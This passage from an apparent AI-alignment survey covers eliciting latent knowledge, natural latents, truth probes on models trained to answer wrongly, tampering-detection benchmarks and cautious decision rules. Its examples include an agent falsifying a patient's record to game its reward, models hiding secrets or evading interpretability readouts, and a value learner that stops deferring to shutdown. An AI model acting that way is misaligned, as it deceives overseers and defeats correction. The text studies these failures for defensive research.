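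The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. The two reporters disagree only when the person would be wrong:

| Situation | Person's belief, used as the label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in plain view | safe | safe | safe |
| Theft in plain view | stolen | stolen | stolen |
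| Theft hidden by a fake image | safe | stolen | safe |

The obvious training data are situations where people can be sure of the answer, like those in the first two rows. Both reporters fit such data perfectly, so adding more of it doesn't separate them. Examples like the third row would, but people would label them wrongly, which would favour the human simulator. Demski's bridge-building classifier has the same weakness, since it can learn to predict people's labels instead of learning the concept they mean.

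### Two fixes and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test each proposed fix by looking for a conceivable case in which it fails. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the outcome, knowing what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulated this observer would contradict the operator's label.

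In the counterexample, the reporter simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred weaknesses. Its answers match the operator's labels as well as the direct translator's do. But the vault's AI system might later tamper with the camera through a physical effect that no person knows about, and even the most thorough person would miss it.

A second proposal is to penalise complicated reporters. The direct translator may be simpler than the human simulator, because it needs only a mapping between the two sets of variables, while the simulator needs a model of what a person believes and a method for drawing inferences from it.

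However, the dictionary's length depends on the predictor. A short dictionary may be enough if the predictor describes a room in terms of solid objects, but each extra layer of description, such as molecules, atoms or quantum fields, can make the dictionary longer, while the human simulator stays the same length. Once the dictionary is longer than the human simulator, the penalty selects the simulator. A preference for short programs, like the one Hibbard uses to choose models, therefore does not guarantee a correct match.

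Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computing time. The direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, whereas the human simulator has to make its own. This advantage could grow with the size of the predictor, but it may vanish if the training questions are so easy that simulating a person's answers takes little computation.

These worst-case counterexamples show that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. The direct translator must also compute the person's variables from the predictor's, which may be impossible if the predictor has no counterpart to a concept such as "diamond".

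### Variables that another model must also contain

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when a hidden variable in one model must be a function of the hidden variables in another. Two agents, Alice and Bob, agree on the probabilities of two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They may explain these observations with different hidden variables, Λ_A and Λ_B. A hidden variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

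- Mediation: Λ accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ on their own, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium roughly meets both conditions. One can estimate it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once the temperature is known, knowing the detailed state of one portion is almost no help in predicting the state of another some distance away.

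If Alice's hidden variable Λ_A is a natural latent and Bob's hidden variable Λ_B satisfies mediation, then Λ_A is a function of Λ_B. This is because Λ_B must contain any information that X₁ and X₂ share, and both of them contain Λ_A. Among variables that satisfy mediation, only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

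The theorem also holds approximately. Let H(Λ | X) be the entropy of Λ given X, meaning the average uncertainty about Λ that remains once X is known, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has none. Let ε_red be the larger of H(Λ_A | X₁) and H(Λ_A | X₂). Let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given Λ_B, which is zero if mediation holds exactly. Then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2 · ε_red

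Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, but two inequalities are enough. Write I(Y; Z | W) for the information that Y and Z share beyond what W already provides:

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ I(Λ_A; X₁ | Λ_B) + H(Λ_A | X₁)

I(Λ_A; X₁ | Λ_B) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | Λ_B) + H(Λ_A | X₂)

The first holds because learning X₁ as well as Λ_B leaves at most H(Λ_A | X₁) of uncertainty about Λ_A. The second holds because X₂ contains all but H(Λ_A | X₂) of the information in Λ_A. Substituting the second into the first gives the theorem.

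### Ten tosses of a coin

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Let X₁ be the first five tosses, X₂ the next five, and Λ_A the choice of coin. Mediation holds exactly, because the tosses are independent once the coin is fixed. Redundancy holds only approximately, because five tosses usually reveal which coin it is but not always:

| Heads in five tosses | Probability | Chance that the likelier coin is the right one | Uncertainty left, in bits |
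|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 0.590 | 0.99998 | 0.0003 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.329 | 0.9986 | 0.015 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.081 | 0.90 | 0.469 |

The average uncertainty is 0.043 bits, so ε_red is 0.043. If another model predicts the same tosses and has a hidden variable that makes the two batches independent, then knowing that variable leaves at most 0.086 bits of uncertainty about the coin. The best guess between two options is wrong with a probability of at most half the entropy, which here is 4.3%. With one toss in each batch instead of five, ε_red would be 0.469 and the bound would be 0.94 bits, which is almost useless because the uncertainty can't exceed 1 bit.

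In an example by Wentworth and Lorell, the coin's bias can be anything from 0 to 1, and each batch has 1,000 tosses. The redundant variable is the median of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this median, so by the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors counts, and the limit drops to 0.058 bits.

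### Whether valued things meet the conditions

Hibbard's three-variable world contains an exact natural latent. With the delusion box off, the hidden variable r(10) equals the observations o(9) and p(11), so either observation determines it. By the theorem, r can therefore be recovered from the hidden variables of any model that makes the same predictions and satisfies mediation. In the observationally equivalent model with n, for example, r is true whenever n is false.

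But an agent that used n as if it were r would still get every utility backwards. The theorem guarantees that a correct translation exists but doesn't identify it, so the designers would still need a specification precise enough to pick it out.

The theorem also assumes that both agents divide the observations into the same parts and agree on the probabilities of those parts. A natural latent may not exist. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must pick out most of the candidate meanings before hearing the word. This is good evidence that people converge on many of the same concepts, but weaker evidence that an AI system with different sensors and needs would share them.

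Some valued things probably come close to meeting the conditions. For example, whether John Smith is alive affects almost everything that anyone could observe about him. It is harder for his health to meet them. Under the correct probabilities used earlier, he is ill 20% of the time, which is an uncertainty of 0.72 bits, and seeing his hospital record reduces this only to 0.60 bits. His health is therefore far from redundant if one of the two observables is the record, even if the other is a perfect medical examination. Two good examinations close together would come closer to meeting the conditions. For the happiness of the missing friend, there may be no choice of observables that helps.

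The record itself easily meets both conditions if the hospital keeps two identical copies. An agent that looked for natural latents might therefore find the record more readily than the illness. Anything that leaves the same information in several places is more likely to meet the conditions, whether or not people value it.

### Probes on models trained to give wrong answers

Experiments can test how often a readout follows the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained a copy of each of eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which made 96 models. They trained the models to answer correctly if the name Alice appeared in the prompt, and to make a systematic mistake if the name was Bob. In the addition questions, for example, when the name is Bob, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit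 is one too high.

They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute. A probe trained only on Alice's prompts can learn to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because these are the same for Alice, though they differ for Bob. The two kinds of probe resemble the two reporters, except that the second kind follows the model's output rather than a person's belief.

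The probes mostly followed the truth. Mallen and colleagues measure accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random true statement than to a random false one, so guessing gets 0.5. They then calculate how much of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's a probe recovers:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels, and the ceiling from one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them on Bob's prompts. In a harder test, probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions were applied to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75% of the gap. For the question sets on capital cities and authors, the floor and ceiling were too close together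 for the recovered percentage to be reliable. On the other sets, the best method recovered between 40% of the gap (science questions) and 92% (questions such as which hemisphere a city is in).

The choice of layer mattered too. Probes on middle layers tended to follow the truth, while some on later layers followed the model's wrong output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that performed nearly as well as the best one on the training distribution. This rule needs no labels from prompts where the model is untruthful, so designers could apply it in practice.

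These results are evidence against the idea that training will usually find the wrong reporter. But the training required each model to keep giving correct answers for Alice, which may have kept the truth easy to read. People also knew the answers to all the questions, including the hard ones, so a probe that works on sums might still fail on facts that the model represents using concepts people don't have.

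### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) builds a version of the diamond problem from short computer programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a vault, and then a protector and a robber run some code. Three checks test the vault's shine, hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". Some programs remove the diamond but put in a hard rock or rewrite the checks, so all three still pass.

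The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all the checks passed although the diamond was gone. A detector had to separate these from programs where the checks passed and the diamond remained, without correct labels for any untrusted program. One method trains a probe to recognise failed tampering. In 15% of the untrusted programs, some checks passed and others failed, which suggests interference. A probe trained on these cases may also recognise tampering that made all three checks pass.

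Four methods beat the simple baselines on these programs, but Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how well these methods did. They write in their results that none comes close to a probe trained on the correct labels, but in a summary table they describe all four as close to it.

They also tested the methods on three other datasets. One consists of stories in which an AI system has to make a profit and sometimes plans to deceive the auditor instead. The method based on inconsistent checks did best there but was far from perfect. Another contains functions that pass their tests, and the task is to tell which are correct. No method did better than the baselines on it. This dataset is closer to a problem that programmers face, but it lacks cases where failed tampering leaves strong evidence, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of tampering.

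### Recent readouts of language models

Later researchers have trained models to conceal information. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to hint at a secret word without stating it, and could recover the word both by questioning the model and by reading its internal state. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained three families of models to use a fact but deny knowing it. One model, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective techniques in every setting relied on writing the beginning of a reply and letting the model complete it, which requires no access to the model's internal state.

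*MechELK* (2026) combines several ways of reading and altering activations, and reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. That figure doesn't show how often the method would report knowledge that a model lacks. Other researchers train a second program to answer questions about a model's activations, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second personality within the model itself for this purpose. Both are reporters in the sense of the diamond example, so training could in principle turn either one into a simulator of human judgement.

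In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which identifies words that a model's internal state makes it more likely to produce, immediately or later. For each layer, the lens measures how small changes in the layer's activations affect the model's final activations, and averages this effect over 1,000 texts. Applying the averaged effect to any activation from that layer gives a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the output.

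The activation patterns that the lens reads also affect the model's answers. The experimenters told the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the pattern for its choice with the pattern for another item. The new item was then among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They also split the model's fuller representation of each concept into the part the lens can read and the remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

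The lens is relevant to matching because designers could use it to check whether a model represents a concept such as tampering before the model acts. But the lens can miss information that a model is using. When the model continued a passage set in the past, it chose words in the right tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the experimenters asked when the events took place. In its basic form, the lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment. A hidden variable in an agent's model of the physical world may have no such word.

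A model's description of a scene can also differ from what is true. If a model has learned to describe scenes as people would, the lens might show "safe" for a stolen diamond because a person would believe it was safe. The lens could still reveal the theft if the model represents it in other words, as it did with fake search results in one published example. The lens can therefore give evidence against a match, but a reassuring reading doesn't confirm one.

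### Searching for plans that pass the check

An agent that searches for good plans is more likely to expose a readout's errors than a fixed set of questions is. Suppose a readout detects 95% of plans that falsify John Smith's record, and its misses are independent. If the agent considers 20 such plans, the chance that the readout misses at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 plans, it is 99.4%. The agent then prefers a missed plan to treating him, because it gives falsification a utility of 0.99 and treatment 0.90. In practice, similar plans would tend to pass or fail together, so the risk depends on how many substantially different plans the agent can find.

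The early experiments don't measure this risk. Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets, with no pressure to evade the detectors, and recommend testing the detectors against agents that have an incentive to evade them. Mallen and colleagues fitted their probes after training the models, so nothing rewarded a model for hiding the truth from a probe. The models that deny knowing a secret are a harder test, but they were trained to deny it in words, not to hide it from a readout of their internal state.

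Experiments with the Jacobian lens show that both instructions and training can change what a readout detects. When models were told to concentrate on a topic while copying an unrelated text, the topic often appeared in the lens. It appeared less often when they were told to ignore it, but still more often than when it wasn't mentioned. The models therefore have partial control over what the lens shows.

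In another experiment, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* trained a model to state ethical principles if interrupted and asked to reflect. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in the lens even without an interruption, and the model's behaviour improved. Removing these representations largely reversed the improvement, so the lens was still reading something that guided the model's behaviour. This is encouraging, but the training rewarded statements of good principles. Training that rewarded a model for reaching a goal while keeping "tampering" out of the lens might instead move the same information into the part of its activations that the lens can't read.

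## Choosing actions when the utility function may be wrong

Designers who can't confirm that an agent's utility function is right can still limit the damage if it is wrong. They can have the agent keep several candidate utility functions, restrict how hard it searches for a good plan, or make it plan for the worst of the models it considers possible. All of these methods reduce performance, and they fail if none of the possibilities the agent considers is close to the truth.

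### A pool of utility functions

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability P(u | h) that depends on the interaction history h. The value of an action a is then an average over both futures and utility functions:

v(ha) = Σ over h′ of P(h′ | ha) · Σ over u of P(u | h′) · u(h′)

Here h′ ranges over the complete histories that could follow the action. The agent judges each history by the probabilities that the utility functions would have if that history occurred.

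*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that delivers a sandwich to someone who may be at home or at work. Suppose the drone has two equally likely utility functions, one for each place, and a delivery to the right place is worth 1. Flying straight to either place has an expected value of 0.5. If a phone call would reveal the right place and the delay reduces the value by 0.05, calling first has an expected value of 0.95, so the drone has a reason to call even though nobody programmed it to.

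This kind of uncertainty also protects against matching errors. Treating John Smith scores 0.90 whether the designers meant his health or his hospital record. Falsifying the record scores 0.99 if they meant the record and 0 if they meant his health. If the agent assigns probability p to the record, falsification has an expected score of 0.99p, so the agent treats him unless p is above 0.909. Even an agent that is 90% sure of the wrong goal, the record, still treats him, because falsification would gain only 0.09 if that goal were right and would lose 0.90 if the designers meant his health.

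One objection is that the agent stops deferring to people once it thinks it has learned enough. With p = 0.95, it would falsify the record if left alone, for an expected value of 0.94. If it could ask the designers first, its expected value would be 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.90, or about 0.985, so asking adds 0.045. With p = 0.999, asking adds only 0.0009. If asking also reduces utility by 0.01, the agent stops asking when the probability it gives to his health falls below about 1.1%. Such an agent also treats a shutdown order only as information about its goal, so it loses its reason to obey once it is confident enough about that goal.

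This does no harm if the agent has learned the right goal by then. But Bayes' theorem can't raise a probability from zero. Suppose the pool contains the records of two hospitals but not John Smith's health. As evidence accumulates, the agent will usually become more certain of one of the records, and it has to interpret the designers' protests as mistakes or as support for the other record. A large pool makes this less likely, but the agent also needs a rule for what counts as evidence about a utility function. With a bad rule, it can steer its learning towards an easy goal, like the child who chose which parent to ask.

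### The written goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a rule for choosing actions that treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about the one the designer wants. The designer presumably wrote a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. Any other reward function that fits this behaviour equally well remains a candidate.

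Their reward functions have the form w · φ. The vector φ counts features of the robot's path, such as its steps on grass, and w gives a weight to each feature. Let φ̃ be the average counts when a robot follows the written reward in the designer's training environment. The probability that w is the intended set of weights is then proportional to

P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer might have written. A set of weights becomes more probable if the behaviour the designer chose scores well under it compared with the alternatives.

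In the main example, a robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer never thinks of lava, and the training map contains none. Every path in training has a lava count of zero, so the weight on lava drops out of the formula. The robot learns nothing about this weight, which is correct because the designer gave no thought to it.

The robot still has to choose an action despite its uncertainty. Suppose each step on dirt lowers the reward by 0.1. One route takes ten steps on dirt, and a shortcut takes four steps on dirt and two on lava. The written reward gives lava a weight of 0, but the robot considers −5, 0 and +5 equally likely to be the true weight.

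| How the robot scores a route | Dirt route | Shortcut over lava |
|---|---|---|
| Written reward | −1 | −0.4 |
| Average over the three weights | −1 | −0.4 |
| Worst of the three weights | −1 | −10.4 |

If the robot averages over the possible weights, it drives into the lava, just as it would with the written reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make it choose the plan whose worst-case reward across a sample of those weights is highest.

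"Inverse Reward Design" tested a cautious robot in a grid world called Lavaland, with training maps of dirt and grass and test maps that were 5% lava. The cautious robot entered the lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. This was also true when the robot had no lava detector and perceived each type of terrain only as 50 noisy numbers. The method worked less well when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because it could label lava as a target.

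Another version resembles the hospital record problem. Two sensors agreed about all the terrain in training, but in the test one identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. Similarly, if John Smith's record and his health always agreed in training, we can't tell from the written goal which of them the designers meant. An agent that plans for whichever interpretation gives the lower score will treat him, because treatment scores 0.90 under both.

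The drawback of worst-case planning is that the robot avoids unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid even a giant pot of gold. The robot's choice also depends on where the designers set zero on the reward scale. If they shift the scale so that one of two actions always scores 0, the robot takes that action unless the other is better under every candidate weight. In tests by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, scoring plans relative to typical behaviour in training worked best.

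The prior must also include something close to the intended reward. If the robot perceived terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those values would express what the designer wants. If so, being cautious about the weights would not fix the problem, because every choice of weights would be wrong.

### Choosing from the best of a trusted distribution

A quantilizer limits how far an agent can exploit errors in its utility function, without correcting them. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents Jessica Taylor's design as an error-tolerant alternative to maximising expected utility. The designers start with a distribution of actions they trust, such as what people do in the same job. The quantilizer ranks these actions by computed utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution (q here is not the environment model). With q = 0.01, it picks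 from the 1% of human actions that it ranks highest.

Let b(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each action in it by 1/q and reduces all the others to zero. An action on the boundary may be partly included. Q(a) is therefore never more than b(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that the utility function overlooks, and c(a) is never negative, then

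Σ over a of Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ over a of b(a) · c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of an agent that imitates people. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or how wrong the utility function is. Suppose hospital staff falsify a record instead of treating the patient in one case in a million. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer does this in one case in ten thousand, which is exactly the limit, because falsification has the highest computed utility and all of it falls within the top 1%. An agent that maximises the same utility function falsifies the record whenever it can.

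A smaller q gives more utility and less protection. If computed utilities are normally distributed when people act, the exchange looks like this:

| q | Average gain in computed utility, in standard deviations | Limit on a base risk of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 1 in 100 |

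From each row to the next, the risk grows tenfold and the gain in utility shrinks. A quantilizer is also of little use for tasks that people almost never accomplish. If people would find a working cure once in a billion attempts, q has to be about one in a billion. The upper limit on a risk with a base probability of one in a million is then 1,000, which is meaningless because a probability can't exceed 1.

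The gain in computed utility may not be a gain in true value either. In the earlier example, true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the agent overrates one plan in a thousand by 10. With q = 0.01, about a tenth of the quantilizer's choices are overrated plans, and the average true value of its choices is 2.4. With q = 0.001, overrated plans fill almost the whole top fraction, and the average falls to about zero. To choose q well, the designers would have to know roughly how common such errors are.

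The guarantee depends on the trusted distribution being as safe as the designers believe. If they learn it from records of human behaviour, it is another approximate model, and the frequencies of the rarest actions are the hardest to estimate. A model that overestimates the frequency of falsification by a factor of 100 raises the limit in the example from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred.

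The condition that c(a) is never negative matters too. Suppose some actions have enormous side effects, good and bad, that cancel out on average when people act. The base cost is then about zero, but the top 1% may contain only the actions with bad effects.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. If the agent makes three decisions with q = 0.01, the probability of a given sequence can rise by a factor of 100 at each decision, or a million in total. If the base risk is one in a million, the upper limit on the agent's risk is then 1. To keep the original limit, the designers have to apply the rule once to complete plans, which requires a trusted distribution of such plans.

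### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply worst-case planning to the agent's models of the world. Their agent gives many models a probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' theorem. It lists the models from the most to the least probable and keeps those at the top until they cover more than a fraction β of the total. It then chooses the policy π with the best value in the worst of the models it has kept:

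max over π of (min over kept models ν of V(π, ν))

An agent like this rarely tries anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a person, who can act in its place. At each step, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and calculates what that mentor would achieve in that world. It lets the mentor act if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

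Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually receives at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of calling the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of one half. In the long run, the agent takes the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

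Their safety theorem covers any event E that has never happened, provided that deciding whether E has occurred takes little enough computation. For any such event, there is a model μ_E that agrees with the true environment μ until E happens and predicts zero reward from then on. No evidence gathered before E can favour one over the other. While the agent keeps μ_E, any plan that would immediately cause E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or calls the mentor.

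The agent might still drop μ_E if a run of misleading evidence made it improbable. By a standard inequality for random processes, the chance that its probability ever falls to a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is therefore at most

(1 − β) / w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the prior probability of μ_E. In Hibbard's three-variable world, observationally equivalent models kept the agent from learning which variable the designers meant. Here the same equivalence helps the designers, because the agent can't rule out that a new kind of event would be a disaster.

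The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. If nobody has ever falsified a hospital record, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first, even if its reward depends on the record. But the theorem also applies to good events, so the agent will probably not invent a new treatment either, unless the mentor takes the decisive step.

This can require extreme pessimism. If w(μ_E) is one in a million and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, β has to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone for a while first, so that the true model becomes probable before the agent takes over. Their performance results apply only in the long run, with no limit on how long the agent takes to get there, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models.

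The theorem also requires μ to be in the agent's set of models. If it isn't, every model the agent keeps may be too optimistic about the same plan, so relying on the worst case among them gives no protection. The assumption is easy to accept if the set includes all computable models, but then the agent is impossible to run.

Pessimism can greatly reduce an agent's utility even when the right model is in the set. Suppose an agent in the three-variable world applies this rule to its model-based utility, with odds of 64 to 1 in favor of the model with r over the model with n. If β is 0.95, the agent keeps only the model with r, which has 98.5% of the probability, and gets a utility of 1 at each step. If β is 0.99, it keeps both models, and any value it gives to a has a utility of 0 under one of them. It can then guarantee an average of only about 0.5, by matching r half the time. It loses half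 its true utility because of a model with a probability of 1.5%, and it never recovers this loss because no observation separates the two models.

### Rejecting actions that might cause harm

Worst-case reasoning can also be used to check an agent that chooses its actions in some other way. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and rejects the action if the estimate is too high. The guardrail has a set of theories about the world, each with a probability and a prediction of how likely harm is.

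| Theory | Probability of the theory | Harm it predicts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.0050 |

With these numbers, the average predicted harm is the sum of the products, about 0.8%. A guardrail that rejects anything above 5% would allow the action, but if theory C is true, the real risk is 50%.

The first method of Bengio and colleagues uses theory C, which has the largest product, so the guardrail rejects the action. If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the probability of the true theory approaches 1, and after some point the chosen theory's predicted probability of harm is never below the true probability. Bengio and colleagues prove that this point exists but don't show when it comes. An agent's actions change the data it receives, so its data don't meet the assumption of independent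 draws.

Their second method drops that assumption. The guardrail ranks the theories by probability and keeps a theory if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. It then uses the highest harm that any of these theories predicts. With probability at least 1 − δ, this figure is never below the true probability of harm, provided that

α < δ · (prior probability of the true theory)

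Suppose the true theory has a prior probability of 0.1 and the designers want δ = 0.05. Then α must be below 0.005, so theory C, with a probability of 0.01, stays in the set, and the guardrail reports a risk of 50%. With α = 0.05, C would drop out and the reported risk would be 2%, but the designers would lose the guarantee. They also don't know which theory is true, so they can only guess its prior. If that prior were one in a trillion, the guardrail would have to keep almost every theory that the evidence hasn't refuted.

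Bengio and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The machine exploded if a single reward exceeded a certain level, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for each setting. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the risk of arms with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. With values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average predicted harm.

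The risk limit also matters. Many explosions still occurred under a guardrail that used the true probabilities and allowed a 10% risk at each step. At that risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is 93%.

Bengio and colleagues also discuss a case much like John Smith's, in which one theory predicts whether harm occurs and another predicts whether the system records it. While the recording works, the two theories fit the data equally well, so the data don't change their relative odds. If α is small enough, the guardrail will probably keep both. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the record as harmful, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

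The first attempt to falsify the record matters most, because once a false entry has appeared, the theory about recorded harm predicts the data better and the guardrail may discard the theory that the designers meant. The guardrail is a better defence against a matching error than choosing the most probable theory, but it works only if somebody has included a theory about actual harm in the set. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into something a theory can predict.

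They also leave open how to limit excessive caution and how to account for errors in a neural network's risk estimates. Because of the optimizer's curse, an agent that searches for actions with acceptable estimated risk may find the ones whose risk the network underestimates.

### When a model makes no prediction

When a program in AIXI's mixture stops producing observations, the probabilities it gives to the next one add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter compare interpreting the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies with interpreting it as ignorance about what happens next. Under the second interpretation, the program represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of spreading the missing probability over possible futures. Wyeth and Hutter then value a plan with a Choquet integral, which in this setting equals the plan's expected utility under the worst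 distribution in the set.

The choice between these interpretations can reverse a decision. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but half the time the interaction ends before it pays. The payments count for 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. The value of always taking action 2 depends on what the agent assumes about the missing half:

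| Interpretation of the missing probability | Value of always taking action 2 |
|---|---|
| The agent dies and receives nothing more | 2/3 |
| Anything might happen, and the agent assumes the worst | 4/3 |
| The agent ignores it and rescales the rest to 1 | 2 |

In the second row, the worst outcome is a reward of 1 at each later step, the smallest reward in the example. An agent that assumes the worst therefore accepts a gamble that it would refuse if it treated the missing probability as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They also concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism.

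A hypothesis that is a set of distributions doesn't have to describe the world completely. It could specify that the hospital updates its records within a week, for example, and leave John Smith's behaviour open. Appel and Kosoy (2025) have applied imprecise probabilities of this kind to robust decision-making. In this line of research, known as infra-Bayesianism, an agent typically maximises its expected utility under the worst distribution that a hypothesis allows. The true distribution then only has to lie within one of the agent's sets, which is a weaker requirement than having one model that is exactly right. But the more a hypothesis leaves open, the worse its worst case becomes, and the less expected utility the agent can guarantee.

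### Verified bounds and estimated risks

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches in which designers would obtain a quantitative guarantee before relying on a system. The guarantee requires a world model of the system's environment, a safety specification stating the property the system must have, and a verifier that checks whether the system has that property according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, a limit on the probability of a violation, or a result that holds only in the long run. Bengio and colleagues designed their limits on harm for use in such a verifier.

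The world model can be incomplete as long as it covers every effect that matters to the specification, and it should exaggerate the dangers where possible. For example, if an automatic pump must never deliver more than 5 milligrams of a drug per hour, the designers can use a model in which the pump runs 10% faster than it ever has in tests. If the verifier shows that the dose stays below the limit even in this model, an error of a few per cent in the model won't push the real dose over the limit. However, the pump then has to run below its real capacity.

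It is much harder to do this for John Smith's health, because the designers would have to know which direction to exaggerate in. Any mistake in the world model or the specification also carries over into a verified guarantee. If the agent has matched "healthy" to the hospital record, the verifier can correctly prove that the record will almost always show Smith as healthy. Likewise, the world model that passed every test but lacked one rule would have supported valid proofs of false conclusions.

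Hibbard argued in 2015 that nobody is likely to prove the ethical properties of an agent that acts in the real world. Yampolskiy and Fox had warned that building AI beyond human level without a provably safe design risks disaster, although they considered the mathematics very hard. Hibbard replied that anything an agent proves about its environment is a statement about probabilities, which depend on an arbitrary choice of prior. Even a proof about the agent's own internal states relies on assumptions about the hardware that might be false, because the laws of physics aren't settled.

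He also thinks that goals stated as logical conditions are brittle. "Do not kill any humans or allow them to be killed" may be impossible to satisfy when a gunman is about to shoot someone. If the designers ask the agent to minimise deaths instead, it has to solve an optimisation problem, which a real agent can do only approximately. A utility function still ranks the available actions in a situation nobody foresaw.

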